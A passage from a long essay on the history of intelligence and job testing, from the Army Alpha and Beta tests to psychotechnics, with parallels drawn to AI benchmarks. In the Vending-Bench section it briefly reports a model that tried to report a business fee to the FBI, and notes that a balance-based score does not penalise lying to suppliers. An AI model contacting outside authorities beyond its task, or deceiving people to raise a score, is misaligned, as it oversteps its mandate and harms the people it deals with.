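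Scorers added up the points, to a maximum of 212 on Alpha and 118 on Beta, and converted each total into one of seven letter grades from A to D−. On Alpha, a man needed roughly 65% of the points for an A and 50% for a B. An officer could not tell from the grade whether a man was good at arithmetic or at vocabulary.

### What the Army did with the scores

Few men received a different posting because of their scores. Between late April and the end of November 1918, the psychologists recommended 7,749 men for discharge, 9,871 for labour battalions, and 9,432 for development battalions, where the Army observed doubtful recruits and gave them preliminary training. These 27,052 men were less than 2% of those tested, and the Army did not have to follow the recommendations.

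The grades also had effects that are harder to count. Warne and colleagues report that a low score could prevent a promotion, and that some officers used the grades to balance their units while others ignored them. Yerkes wrote that after the first trial about 75% of the regimental and company commanders who knew the ratings approved of them. Zeidner and Drucker recount that the Army nevertheless investigated his programme three times. The commanders' approval is weak evidence that the tests worked, since an officer can find a grade convenient without learning whether the men he passed over would have done just as well.

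The scores of 45,653 men corresponded to a "mental age" below ten. Yerkes also thought it extremely improbable that many of these men were worth the cost of equipping and training them. This is a claim of inability, but he gave no figures on how such men had performed as soldiers.

Yerkes held that general intelligence was the best single indication of how useful a man would be in any occupation. Walter Dill Scott and Walter Bingham, two other psychologists in the war effort, argued instead for testing a man's skill in a particular trade or his aptitude for it. Both had worked on selecting salesmen, and they ran a committee that recorded recruits' civilian occupations and checked their skills with trade tests. Scott also introduced a scale on which an officer rated another by comparing him with officers he already knew.

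Trade tests were closer to the job, but a general test could be used for every job and for eighteen-year-olds who had never had a trade. The Army dropped its general testing programme in 1919 without settling the matter, and kept only a rudimentary system for classifying personnel. Businesses and schools were much keener and kept asking Yerkes for the Army's methods. Many employers also adopted oral trade tests in the 1920s.

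### How the scores compared with other evidence

The Army psychologists checked their tests against more outside evidence than almost any testers before them. These are the main correlations that Warne and colleagues and Brigham report:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Beta with Alpha | .81 |
| Beta with Stanford-Binet | .73 |
| Alpha with schooling | .75 |
| Beta with schooling | .67 |
| Stanford-Binet with schooling | .65 |

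These high figures show that the three tests ranked men in much the same order, so a recruit's grade didn't depend heavily on which one he took. But Terman helped develop all three, and agreement between tests by the same people is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent measure. The psychologists also designed Beta for men who couldn't take Alpha, but they could compare the two tests only on men who could.

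Brigham called the correlation with schooling the best proof that the tests measured intelligence. He reasoned that schools weed out the less able, so intelligent people stay longer. But the correlation would be equally high if schooling taught people to do the tests. To exclude this explanation, the Army psychologists compared 660 officers who had never gone beyond the eighth grade with 13,943 recruits who had. The officers scored slightly higher, so the test did not measure years of schooling alone. However, men who became officers despite so little schooling were an unusual group, and they may have learned much of what they needed for Alpha at work or from books.

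Evidence from military life was more direct. Sixty company commanders named their ten best and ten poorest privates, and the best privates tended to have higher grades. Among 1,375 candidates in officer training camps, about nine in ten of those with an A or B received commissions, compared with roughly four in ten of those below C+. The grade therefore helped to predict success, but excluding everyone below C+ would have turned away many men who became officers. The comparison may also overstate how well the test predicted success. Commanders received the grades and used them to select men for officer training, so a good grade may itself have helped a man succeed.

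A test's name can be a poor guide to what it measures. In the "practical judgment" part of Alpha, men chose among three answers to questions such as why beef is a better food than cabbage. Of all the parts, it was the worst at distinguishing officers from enlisted men but the best at distinguishing enlisted men from people in institutions for the "feeble-minded", as they were then called. Brigham suspected that it didn't measure practical judgment, and that the least able simply fell for the one silly answer in each question. The Army's own report admitted that the results of the X's and O's part of Beta could not be interpreted.

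### Gould's criticism and the reply

The best-known attack on these tests is in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Gould argued that Beta asked immigrants about things they had never seen, such as a phonograph horn, and that recruits took it in a confused and frightening rush. He considered it ludicrous to think the test measured intelligence. When he gave it to 53 Harvard students, most failed to finish three of the seven parts, and six earned only a C.

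Warne and colleagues checked the Army's records and found that Gould had left out a good deal. The psychologists had tried longer time limits and shortened them because literate men found Beta too easy. Gould quoted the only unfavourable report among fourteen from Camp Hancock, in which an officer said that men at the back of a crowded room couldn't hear. He attributed it to the camp's chief tester, but none of the fourteen officers had conducted the tests. Gould also exaggerated when he claimed that vast numbers of men had scored zero, since only 4% of Beta examinees scored below 10 points in total.

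The records support some of Gould's complaints, though. Men took the tests in mess halls and storage buildings, sometimes sitting on the floor. Examiners told men taking Alpha what the test was for but didn't tell men taking Beta. Zeidner and Drucker agreed with Gould that the pictures depended on American culture. Warne and colleagues recommend Beta as requiring little cultural knowledge, except for the picture test.

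Warne and colleagues also gave Beta to 205 psychology students at an American university that admits almost anyone. They disclosed that they already disliked Gould's book, and published their analysis plan before analysing the data. Students' total scores correlated .38 with their self-reported scores on the ACT, a college admissions test, and .14 with their college grades. Almost all parts of Beta correlated positively with one another, and a statistical model with a single general factor fitted the scores as well as one with two factors. Reliability was poor, at .49.

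This replication shows that Beta still ranks students somewhat as a modern test does, but not whether a farm labourer who had never held a pencil understood mimed instructions in a crowded hall in 1918. The historical records are more informative about that. Among white recruits with only a fourth-grade education, those born abroad scored slightly higher than those born in the United States, which would be surprising if the instructions had confused foreigners in particular. Positive correlations don't settle whether Beta measured "intelligence" either, since familiarity with pencils, school exercises and timed work could also produce them.

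Warne and colleagues make a good case that Beta was a well-made test for its time, so Gould was wrong to treat it as worthless. But a test good enough for a first sorting of recruits can still be unable to support conclusions about heredity or nationality. Warne and colleagues grant that some comparisons between groups are unreliable because recruits were assigned to Alpha or Beta inconsistently.

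### From sorting recruits to ranking nations

It is uncertain how far the Army psychologists believed they had measured inborn ability. Warne and colleagues found the phrase "innate intelligence" only twice in the 890-page official report, which also discussed how schooling and poor health might affect scores. But the shorter book that Yerkes published with Clarence Yoakum in 1920 claimed in three places that the tests measured innate intelligence. Yerkes hoped to apply the Army's lessons in "human engineering" to civilian life, according to *Psychologists and the War* (1972). His colleague Henry Goddard recommended the beehive as a model, with a task for each grade of intelligence.

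The public mostly heard that the average American had a mental age of 13. Statisticians had converted the scores of about 94,000 white recruits to the Stanford-Binet scale, and the average was just over 13 years. Brigham, who had worked on the tests, thought it ridiculous to conclude that the average citizen had the mind of a child of that age. A "mental age" was only a score, and the standard for fourteen-year-olds came from some 82 children who happened to be tested in California. The adult levels of the scale were based on small, unrepresentative groups, including 30 businessmen and 150 unemployed migrants. If a far larger sample of men fell short of that standard, the sensible conclusion was that the standard was wrong.

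The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) made a similar objection in *The Mental Age of Americans*, the first of six articles for the *New Republic*. He wrote that the average adult intelligence cannot be less than the average adult intelligence, and that claiming otherwise was as silly as saying the average mile was three quarters of a mile long. This is right about "intelligence" but does not fully refute the figure, because adults could on average score no higher than thirteen-year-olds if test scores stopped rising at about that age. Such a plateau would reflect the tests and how people develop, and would not be a reason for alarm about the nation.

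Another of Lippmann's objections has held up better. He accepted that tests might help considerably in sorting children into school classes, but argued in *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* that even an excellent device for grading schoolchildren would not necessarily be a reliable test of intelligence. In modern validity terms, evidence for a decision claim or a prediction claim is not automatically evidence for a capability claim.

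Terman replied in the same magazine, mostly with sarcasm, pretending that Lippmann had uncovered a cult of testers who wanted to run society. But he did declare that year, "There is nothing about an individual as important as his IQ," a line quoted in *The March of the Psychos* on the website History Matters. Edwin Boring, who had helped to analyse the Army data, was more careful. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, he pointed out that some competent Army surgeons had scored low, and that nobody doubted their value to the Army. He thought people were mistaken to take the rating as a description of a man's whole mental make-up.

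Brigham used the records of about 12,000 foreign-born recruits and found that immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher. Those who had arrived before about 1902 did as well as the native-born. An obvious explanation is that people learn the language and customs of the country they live in, but Brigham concluded that each wave of immigrants had been less intelligent than the last. He attributed the supposed decline to a growing share of southern and eastern Europeans, whom he ranked below northern Europeans, and he placed Black Americans lowest of all.

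To compare races rather than countries, Brigham estimated what percentage of each European country's blood was "Nordic", "Alpine" and "Mediterranean", admitting that he was a novice in anthropology. He also rejected the demand that testers compare only groups with equal educational opportunities. Yet when Warne and colleagues compared recruits with equal schooling, most of the gap between foreign-born and native-born white men disappeared. Among those with an eighth-grade education, median Beta scores differed by 1.9 points out of 118. Brigham had carefully converted all the tests to a common scale, but neither that nor better statistics could have justified his conclusion, because they could not show why one group had scored higher than another.

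Yerkes wrote the foreword and recommended the book to lawmakers as a work of facts rather than theories or opinions. In 1924 Congress passed an immigration law that capped arrivals from each country at 2% of the people from that country counted in the 1890 census. Few southern and eastern Europeans had arrived by then, so the law largely excluded them. Gould argued that members of Congress continually cited the Army data in the debates. The psychologists Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein reviewed the congressional testimony in 1983 and concluded that ethnic and religious prejudice and economic worries had probably mattered more than the Army data.

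Even Gould conceded that Congress might have restricted immigration without the tests. A quota law was already in force when Brigham was writing, which suggests that test scores were not the main cause. They may, however, have made the stricter law easier to defend. In 1930 Brigham withdrew his claims. He wrote that existing tests could not support comparisons of national and racial groups, and that his study had been "without foundation".

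### Intelligence tests and AI benchmarks

AI evaluators can make the same mistake if they collect scores to compare systems on certain tasks and then treat those scores as measures of general intelligence. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) find that IQ tests and machine-learning benchmarks are built alike. In both, somebody chooses a set of tasks, decides what counts as success, and may combine the results into one overall ranking. "Intelligence" is a word of praise as well as a description, so a ranking by intelligence is also a judgment about which test-takers to value.

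Choosing the tasks for a test involves judging which abilities matter. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark from 2019, averaged the scores on eight tasks, and its makers presented it as a measure of progress towards "general-purpose language understanding". Alpha had also combined eight kinds of question into a single grade. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, who argued that the makers of such benchmarks often choose tasks because they are convenient, with little connection to any theory of what language understanding is. Without further evidence, a model's average supports only a claim about its performance on those eight tasks.

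The choice of evidence also depends on what a test is for. Army psychologists could check test grades against schooling, commissions or officers' opinions, and each comparison supported a different use. In machine learning, researchers have often tested a model on examples drawn at random from the same collection as its training data. A good result supports the claim that the model will do well on more examples of that kind, but not on another dialect or with users in another country. Researchers must decide which of these to check.

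A third similarity is that test results can be self-fulfilling. If a school gives more resources to pupils with high scores, those pupils may do better on the next test, which makes the first test seem to have predicted their success. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li see a similar loop in AI research. Neural networks do well on the popular benchmarks, so they attract money, software and researchers, which improve their scores further. Nobody knows how well other methods would have done with the same investment. The networks' successes are still real, but a benchmark therefore can't show that the losing method was inherently worse, just as a recruit's low grade couldn't show that he had been born with less ability.

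Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point to HELM, a 2022 benchmark for language models, as a better approach. Its designers chose tasks to represent particular uses, reported several measures besides accuracy, and listed what they had left out. They accepted that a single number can sometimes simplify a decision. The Army's letter grades simplified decisions for an officer who wanted companies of roughly equal ability. Brigham thought the grades were too rough for scientific use, but his own conclusions were weak because he had no evidence of what caused the differences in scores.

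## Psychotechnics: imitating a job or testing its parts

The Army wanted one test for hundreds of jobs, but an employer filling a single job can design a test around the mental work that job requires. Psychologists in the psychotechnics movement, which lasted from about 1910 to 1940, built such tests for tram drivers, telephone operators, typesetters and many other workers. They could either reproduce the mental work as a whole in simplified form, or split it into components, such as memory and attention, and test each one separately.

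Münsterberg, a German psychologist at Harvard whose books became standard references for the movement, thought that the choice depended on the job. In some jobs the mental functions are separate, and a psychologist can test them one by one with familiar laboratory methods. In others they work together as a single activity, and testing them separately would not show how they combine. But a test of the whole activity has to be invented for each job. He tried one design on tram drivers and the other on telephone operators, and called the results modest pioneer work.

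### The tram-driver test

Tram companies told Münsterberg that some drivers hardly ever had an accident because they could sense what a confused pedestrian was about to do. He first considered reaction speed, but it did not distinguish the reliable drivers from those with frequent accidents. Slow reactors seemed to have left the job already, which narrowed the range of speeds he could study. He decided that the central skill was to watch many things moving at different speeds and in different directions, and to foresee which would end up on the track.

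He rejected testing this with toy trams. In naval courts, he noted, helmsmen who had steered real ships all their lives became confused when they had to use small models to demonstrate a collision. He wanted the test to require the same kind of thinking as the job, whatever the apparatus looked like.

Münsterberg drew the street as a grid on a card, with a tram track running down the middle. The track had 26 squares, lettered A to Z, with digits on either side. A 1 stood for a pedestrian, who moves one square, a 2 for a horse, which moves two, and a 3 for a car, which moves three. Black digits moved parallel to the track and were harmless, while red digits moved towards it. A red 3 three squares from the track would land on it, so the driver had to call out the letter at that point. A red 3 four squares away would stop short, and one two squares away would cross the track.

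Twelve of these cards lay in a box under a velvet belt with a window in it. As the driver turned a crank, the window moved along the street and showed him five squares of track at a time. Münsterberg timed the driver over all twelve cards and counted the dangers he missed. He noted false alarms too but left them out of the score, so calling out every doubtful letter hurt a driver's result only by taking more time.

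The score combined speed and care:

score = seconds + 10 × omissions

A lower score is better. Münsterberg multiplied omissions by ten so that they would have the same spread as the times. Most drivers took between 180 and 420 seconds, a spread of 240, and made between 4 and 28 omissions, a spread of 24. The weight given to safety relative to speed therefore depended on how much these particular men happened to vary, not on how much delay a tram company should accept to avoid hitting someone.

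| | Seconds | Omissions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student | 223 | 1 | 233 |
| Second-best student | 215 | 3 | 245 |
| Best driver | 270 | 2 | 290 |
| Another good driver | 237 | 11 | 347 |
| Slowest and least careful result he would permit at 250 seconds | 250 | 20 | 450 |

The students in the table were advanced research students in Münsterberg's Harvard laboratory. None of them scored worse than 275, so the worst student beat the best driver by 15 points. If the score measured fitness to drive a tram, the company should have been recruiting in the psychology department. The second-best student even missed more dangers than the best driver, three against two, and still came out 45 points ahead because he was faster. (Münsterberg also wrote that no driver made fewer than four omissions, which cannot be right if his best driver made two.)

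Münsterberg attributed the students' lead to their education and long practice with experiments, and he meant the test only for men of the age and schooling usual among applicants. That restriction is sensible, but if schooling and familiarity with experiments can make every student outscore every driver, they may also affect which of two applicants scores better.

Comparing the drivers was supposed to show that the test worked. The company sent him men who had driven for twenty years or more with almost no accidents, men who had only just escaped dismissal, and men in between. He reported a "far-reaching correspondence" between their results and their service records but published no figures for it, not even an average for the accident-prone group. The old, safe drivers scored about 450, on the line between what he called fair and mediocre, and younger men who were not yet ideal drivers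 often beat them easily.

He offered several explanations for the mismatches: older men adapt less readily to an artificial situation, some accidents are bad luck, others come from recklessness rather than poor foresight, and some men are nervous the first time they take a test. Each is reasonable, but together he could have used them to excuse almost any mismatch, and he collected no data to find out which were true. He also relied on the drivers' opinion that the test felt like driving, which doesn't show that it could identify good drivers.

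Even so, Münsterberg thought a ten-minute test with the cards could keep out perhaps a quarter of the men companies were then hiring. To justify rejecting them, someone would have had to find out how many would have driven safely.

### The telephone-operator test

Connecting a telephone call took an operator fourteen separate mental and physical steps. She normally handled about 150 calls an hour, and in extreme cases more than 300. Over a third of new operators left within six months, after the company had paid to train them, so one city's telephone company asked Münsterberg whether he could identify suitable women in advance. In *Experiments in the Interest of Telephone Service*, another chapter of his 1913 book, he describes how he tested about thirty trainees on eight functions:

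| Function | Task |
|---|---|
| Memory | Write down numbers of 4 to 12 digits after hearing them |
| Attention | Cross out every "a" on a newspaper page for six minutes |
| Intelligence | Recall the missing word from each of 24 related pairs |
| Judgment of distance | Mark the middle of each edge of a sheet of paper |
| Speed of movement | Draw zigzags for ten seconds |
| Speed of sorting | Sort 48 cards into four piles |
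| Accuracy of movement | Hit three small crosses with a pencil, in time to a metronome |
| Speed of association | Say the first word that comes to mind on hearing each of six words |

Münsterberg ranked the women on each measure and averaged the ranks. One woman came 7th in memory, 15th for letters crossed out, 3rd for letters overlooked, 21st in word pairs, 11th in judging distance, 16th in association and 6th in sorting, for an average of 11.3. Both letter ranks measured attention, so attention counted double. Münsterberg weighted every rank equally to avoid being arbitrary, but he admitted that some functions probably deserved more weight. If he had also doubled the word-pairs rank, which measured intelligence, this woman's average would have been 12.5.

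He had included the pencil-and-crosses task because operators must hit the right hole in the switchboard. Many of the women could not keep up with the metronome, so he dropped the task's results. The final ranking therefore left out the part most like an operator's physical work.

The check on this test was much better than the one on the drivers. The company was sceptical and had hidden some experienced operators among the trainees, including women who taught at its training school. Münsterberg ranked them at the top without knowing who they were. After three months, the women at the bottom had left or been dismissed. But one woman who ranked low was doing fair work, and two who ranked high were only fair.

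Low scores from the hidden operators would have shown that the test was useless, but their high scores have more than one explanation. The job itself may have produced them, since years of hearing numbers and acting on them at once might improve anyone's memory for digits. The trainees' results avoid this problem because the tests came before the job. But there were only about thirty women in the whole group, Münsterberg didn't report how many had failed, and three months is a short time to judge an operator. Münsterberg himself did not yet recommend that telephone companies adopt the scheme.

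### Link's trials in an arms factory

Henry Link, an American psychologist, published correlations from his work at the Winchester Repeating Arms Company, where he gave eight tests to 73 women. *Employment psychology* reports that 52 were inspectors, who checked handfuls of brass shells for dents, scratches and stains. The other 21 gauged the thickness of the shells' heads, a job so mechanical that they hardly needed to look. Link measured the inspectors' output in pounds of shells per hour over four weeks. He counted only one kind of shell, because women inspecting larger shells would get through more pounds.

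These are the correlations with performance that *Employment psychology* gives for five of the tests:

| Test | Inspectors | Gaugers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking groups of numbers | .72 | −.19 |
| Crossing out every 7 | .63 | .17 |
| Sorting cards | .55 | .05 |
| General intelligence | .14 | .18 |
| Tapping a telegraph key | .14 | .52 |

Link considered a correlation of .40 enough to make a test valuable in a factory. By that standard, three of his tests were good for inspectors and a different one was good for gaugers, although both groups handled shells in the same factory. The number-checking test was the best of the five for one job and the worst for the other. General intelligence, which Yerkes thought the best single guide to a man's usefulness in any occupation, was of little help for either job.

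Link concluded that a test that had worked elsewhere, even in the Army, still needed a trial in each new job. He therefore tried his three best tests on other inspectors. The tests did nearly as well with women who inspected bullets and cartridges but failed almost completely with women who inspected paper shotgun shells. In *Psychological Tests in Business* (1924), Kornhauser and Kingsbury review early employment tests and suggest that the shotgun shell inspectors all worked at about the same rate, so there was hardly any difference in output to predict.

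Link had also picked his three tests from a larger number, which makes results look better than they are. The highest of many correlations is usually high partly by luck, so it usually falls in a new group. The remedy is to check the chosen tests on new people, and Link did so with 94 inspectors whom the factory had hired from both sides of his proposed pass mark. Of the 67 above it, foremen described 34 as satisfactory and one as unsatisfactory. Of the 27 below it, they described one as satisfactory and 17 as unsatisfactory. The foremen gave no opinion on the other 41, and the women below the mark had stayed for an average of only about a week, which gave the foremen little time to judge them.

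A later comparison used the output of 43 inspectors who had worked for at least two months. *Employment psychology* gives correlations of .44 for crossing out numbers, .47 for checking them, and .58 for the two together. Link attributed the fall from .63 and .72 to many of the worst workers having already left. The luck in his original selection may also have contributed.

Link used both of Münsterberg's designs. For women who fed pieces of metal into a machine with a rotating table, he built a test that involved dropping steel balls through a slot in a rotating disk. The scores of 96 operators agreed fairly well with their output, and the factory adopted the test. For men who assembled guns, he tried a test that involved putting together everyday objects such as a mousetrap and a bicycle bell. This task resembles gun assembly far more than crossing out 7s resembles inspecting shells, but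 the results did not justify using the test. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the factory had no output records for the assemblers, so Link had to use their foremen's rankings instead.

Small trials gave unstable results. In *Employment psychology*, a combination of three tests correlated .90 with the foreman's ranking of twelve apprentice toolmakers, then .65 in a group of eleven and .50 in another group of twelve. Link pointed out that the later groups had worked for only three or four days, so their instructors barely knew them. That may explain the lower correlations, but estimates from groups this small are also imprecise. With twelve people, a correlation of .50 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −.10 to +.83.

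Other psychologists had similarly mixed results. Kornhauser and Kingsbury described tests that agreed somewhat with the ratings of tyre finishers in a Canadian rubber factory but not with those of tyre builders, whose work was very similar. An intelligence test showed no relation to output among 400 silk workers and a fair relation among 290 clothing workers. In the clothing factory, the judgments of two experienced interviewers did worse than the test, showing no relation to the later output of the people they had hired. Kornhauser and Kingsbury noted that hardly anybody else had made this comparison. They called the whole record for factory work "a good beginning".

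In *Procedures in employment psychology*, Bingham and Freyd (1926) turned these lessons into eleven steps. The investigator studies the job, settles on a measure of success, and only then chooses tests. After checking the tests against that measure, the investigator compares them with the employer's existing way of hiring and keeps checking them once they are in use. Bingham and Freyd thought that a test's accuracy depended on how far it called for the same adjustments as the job. This view fits Link's results better than a general preference for tests that imitate the job. Crossing out 7s on a page of mixed numbers and inspecting shells both require someone to spot a small difference quickly among many similar things, even though the tasks look different.

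### Germany and the Soviet Union

The German psychologist William Stern introduced the word "psychotechnics" in 1903 for the practical use of psychology in schools and courts. Mülberger (2026), in *Psychotechnics at the start (1903-1914)*, found that the word's use in German books rose after 1910, peaked around 1930 and had nearly ended by the 1950s. The work continued under names such as industrial psychology. One explanation for the change of name is that "psychotechnics" had come to sound like a mechanisation of the soul.

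By 1926, German industrial companies had created 106 psychotechnical positions, 23 universities taught the subject, and about 13,000 people a year took the tests. *Psychotechnics, Nazi Germany, and personality* (Mülberger and Vermeij, 2026) takes these figures from earlier research by Alexandre Métraux. That is only about 120 people a year for each position, but the figures show that companies were paying for psychotechnics at the very time some historians say it was collapsing.

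Historians disagree about what happened next. Anson Rabinbach argued that demand reached saturation in the mid-1920s, that firms cut back because testing was expensive, and that critics rightly accused psychologists of putting a company's interests before scientific neutrality. Siegfried Jaeger and Irmingard Staeuble, writing from a Marxist standpoint, argued that workers stopped cooperating because they saw the tests as a tool of management. The psychologist Friedrich Dorsch blamed the economic crisis and people who misused the tests, followed by the rise in the 1930s of personality typologies tainted by Nazi racial ideas. But he was defending the reputation of his profession and of a mentor who had embraced Nazism.

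Ulrich Geuter, who worked through the German military archives, concluded that applied psychology grew under the Nazis rather than collapsing, because the armed forces wanted psychologists to select officers. Mülberger and Vermeij find his account the most convincing because he had the best sources. Many institutions outside the army also carried on. *Optimizing the German Workforce* (Meskill, 2010) describes a network of public labour offices that lasted from the end of the German Empire into the West German democracy. Between the late 1930s and 1960, about 90% of school leavers went to them for advice and a job.

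In the later 1920s, German psychologists increasingly argued on scientific grounds that separate measurements of memory, attention and reaction speed did not together describe a person at work. The tests left out motivation and conscientiousness, which also mattered. Münsterberg had conceded in 1913 that a test might show whether a man could do a job but not whether he was honest or quarrelsome.

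Psychologists turned to a less scientific remedy, judging a candidate's whole character based partly on how he expressed himself. According to Geuter, they did so because industry and the armed forces wanted willing workers and strong-willed officers. That demand was a reason to assess character, but it is not evidence that the new assessments predicted anything better than the old tests had. The officer examinations later influenced assessment centres, in which several observers watch candidates carry out exercises.

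Politics decided what happened to psychotechnics in the Soviet Union. Psychologists such as Isaak Shpilrein and Solomon Gellerstein built a substantial field in the 1920s. Then the Communist Party launched a campaign against what it regarded as capitalist and "idealistic" thinking, and in 1931 the authorities moved against industrial psychology. In 1936 the Party's Central Committee abolished mental testing in schools. *Social Biography of the Soviet Psychotechnics* (Artemieva, 2011) attributes the field's rise and end to economic, ideological and political conditions, and concludes that state control mostly did harm.

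Critics of the school tests also had theoretical and practical objections, some of which may have been sound. But neither the government ban nor the use of tests for 106 jobs in German industry is evidence of how well the tests predicted performance. Nor are the historical explanations for their decline in Germany, such as high costs and workers' distrust. To learn whether the tests worked, we have to look to trials like Link's.

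### The same choice in AI evaluation

AI evaluators use both designs. Humanity's Last Exam and the Virology Capabilities Test consist of separate questions, each testing knowledge or reasoning that a larger job might require. Terminal-Bench gives a model a whole task in an artificial setting. Cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks used to test hacking, do the same.

Component questions are cheap to run, the same set can serve many purposes, and the results show where a model is weak. These results support claims about the components tested. To conclude that a model can do a whole job, an evaluator needs evidence, such as Link had for his inspectors, that scores on the components correlate with success at that job. A model that answers every question correctly might still choose the wrong next step or forget arrangements it made two days earlier.

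*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests for this kind of failure. It gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for as long as it can. The model has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day, none of which is difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 in cash and stock at the end of its runs, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried, but in its worst run it finished with less than it started with. In a typical failure, a model assumed that a delivery had arrived because it was due, tried to stock the machine with goods that were not there, and never recovered. In one run, Claude decided to close the business and, when the daily fee was still charged, tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

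The model handled orders, prices and deliveries well enough to make a profit in most of its runs, so it could do each part of the job. It failed at coordinating them over a long period, which a set of questions about ordering and pricing would have missed. Newer models have done much better in the simulated shop than those of early 2025, but the result still shows how misleading a component test can be for a system that is good at every component.

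A low score on a component can also mislead. Münsterberg asked whether a colour-blind person could work as a gardener. Someone who can't distinguish red from green may still find strawberries among the leaves by their shape or brightness. He thought that only a study of the work itself could settle the question. Likewise, a model that cannot read a chart may find the same figures in the file used to make the chart. Its failure with charts therefore doesn't show that it cannot analyse a company's accounts.

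Simulations include the coordination that separate questions leave out, but a single score doesn't show which part went wrong. Backlund and Petersson had to read the records of the runs to find out. The failures did not coincide with the point where the text of a run outgrew what a model can take in at once, which they had suspected was the cause. An unfamiliar interface can also make a competent system look incompetent in a simulation, as happened to the helmsmen with their model ships. The designers must also decide what earns points. If the score is the bank balance, a model loses no points by lying to a supplier, just as Münsterberg's drivers lost none by raising false alarms.

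Designers of simulations also have to guess which features of the real situation matter. In Vending-Bench, a formula decided how many simulated customers would buy at a given price, so nobody could haggle. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked it into discounts and free items, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and the shop lost money. This was a single trial with a slightly different model, so the contrast with the simulated profits is only suggestive. Evaluators can check how much bargaining matters by adding customers who haggle to the simulation and seeing whether the same models still perform best.

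## Lists of abilities, from competency frameworks to AI taxonomies

Münsterberg chose the eight functions in his telephone-operator test by thinking about the job himself, and another psychologist might have chosen different ones. Many employers now take the components they test from a list of abilities or competencies, and AI evaluators have begun to write similar lists. The evidence behind such lists is mostly expert judgement, and its quality depends a lot on what information the experts had.

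### From tasks to abilities

*Easing the inferential leap in competency modeling* (Lievens, Sanchez and De Corte, 2004) describes the usual procedure for a *job analysis*. An analyst first lists the job's tasks, and people who know the job rate how important each one is. They then infer from the tasks which knowledge, skills and abilities a worker needs. Each inference is small enough for a colleague to challenge. For example, if a photocopier repairer has to find the fault in a dead machine, the job probably requires reasoning from symptoms to causes.

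The American psychologist Edwin Fleishman gave analysts a common vocabulary for the last step by compiling a list of about fifty human abilities, from oral comprehension to finger dexterity. Each ability has a rating scale that uses familiar tasks as markers. On the scale for oral comprehension, understanding a television commercial is near the bottom and understanding a lecture on advanced physics is near the top. The markers make it more likely that two raters mean the same thing by "high".

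O*NET, the U.S. government's database of occupations, rates hundreds of jobs on scales of this kind. It replaced a dictionary that described jobs mainly by their tasks (Morgeson, 2004). Nurses and electricians have few tasks in common, but O*NET can compare how much oral comprehension each job needs. The drawback is that ability ratings are more abstract. A nurse knows whether she gives injections, but she may never have considered how much deductive reasoning nursing takes. In the research that Lievens and colleagues review, raters judged whole jobs less reliably than single tasks, and their ratings of whole jobs were also more inflated.

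### McClelland's case for testing competence

Stetz and Chmielewski (2015), in *Competency Modeling Documentation*, date the competency movement from David McClelland's 1973 article *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"*. McClelland, a psychologist at Harvard, claimed that employers were relying on tests with little connection to the job, and that school grades and intelligence tests did not predict success at work. Where they seemed to, he attributed this to social class, because children from well-off families tended to get both the high scores and the good jobs. He compared eight students from Wesleyan University, where he had once taught, who had earned straight As in the late 1940s with eight who had barely passed. By the early 1960s he could not tell the two groups apart by their careers. But sixteen men is a small sample, and all had got into a selective college, so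 they probably differed less in ability than people in general do.

McClelland proposed testing people on what the job demands. He thought the way to find out whether someone can drive is to give them a driving test. Similarly, he thought a police force should follow its officers around, list what they do, and test applicants on a sample of those tasks. He also wanted tests of broader qualities that help in many jobs, such as patience and skill in communicating, and most later competency frameworks consist of qualities like these.

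To identify them, he and his colleagues compared outstanding workers with average ones. In a project for the U.S. State Department, they interviewed officers of both kinds about times when their work had gone well or badly, and looked for themes that came up mainly among the outstanding ones. This has an advantage over asking managers what a good officer needs, because it starts from what officers did, or at least remember doing. But a theme such as self-confidence may be a result of success rather than a cause. Chance also produces differences, so a researcher who compares two groups on 67 qualities at the usual 5% significance level should expect about three false findings. And the method can't detect qualities that all the workers share. If every officer can read, literacy won't make the list, even though nobody could do the job without it.

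Gerald Barrett and Robert Depinet replied in 1991 with *A Reconsideration of "Testing for Competence Rather Than for Intelligence"*, which found only limited support in the research for McClelland's main claims. Grades and ability tests did predict performance at work, social class did not explain this away, and nobody had shown that tests of competencies predicted it better. This is a good answer to McClelland's attack on the older tests. It doesn't count against his advice to go and see what police officers do, because an employer can do that and still use an ability test.

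### Competency models compared with job analysis

Many employers adopted the idea of competencies without observing anyone at work. Experts usually receive a broad job description and an account of the company's strategy, and choose the competencies directly. The resulting list is typically short, covers several jobs and is easy for managers to use. Stetz and Chmielewski, who favour competency models, point out that a model is "just a bunch of words" until someone uses it to make decisions.

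The American society of industrial psychologists set up a task force to investigate competency modelling. *The practice of competency modeling* (Shippmann, Ash and colleagues, 2000) reports its findings, which drew on the opinions of 37 experts and included a comparison with job analysis on ten aspects of rigour. The task force found strengths and weaknesses in both approaches but concluded that competency modelling was generally less rigorous, mainly because experts had to go straight from a vague description to a list of human attributes. Competency modellers also tended to keep poor records of how they made their lists.

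Missing records become a problem when someone challenges a decision. Stetz and Chmielewski describe a long court case about a licensing exam for New York teachers. The officials and experts who defended the exam couldn't remember enough about how they had developed it. They had no notes on the information they had gathered and no record of which experts they had consulted. In 2012 the judge wrote that without such evidence it was impossible to determine whether the exam was job-related.

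Lievens and colleagues tested whether information about tasks would improve experts' choices. Raters sorted 67 cards, each describing a competency, into five piles from essential to unimportant. In the first study, 39 graduate students rated three familiar jobs. Some saw only the company's strategy, some only the tasks, and some both, but the differences between these groups were small enough to be due to chance. In every group, the ratings from a panel of four students would have had a reliability of only about .50.

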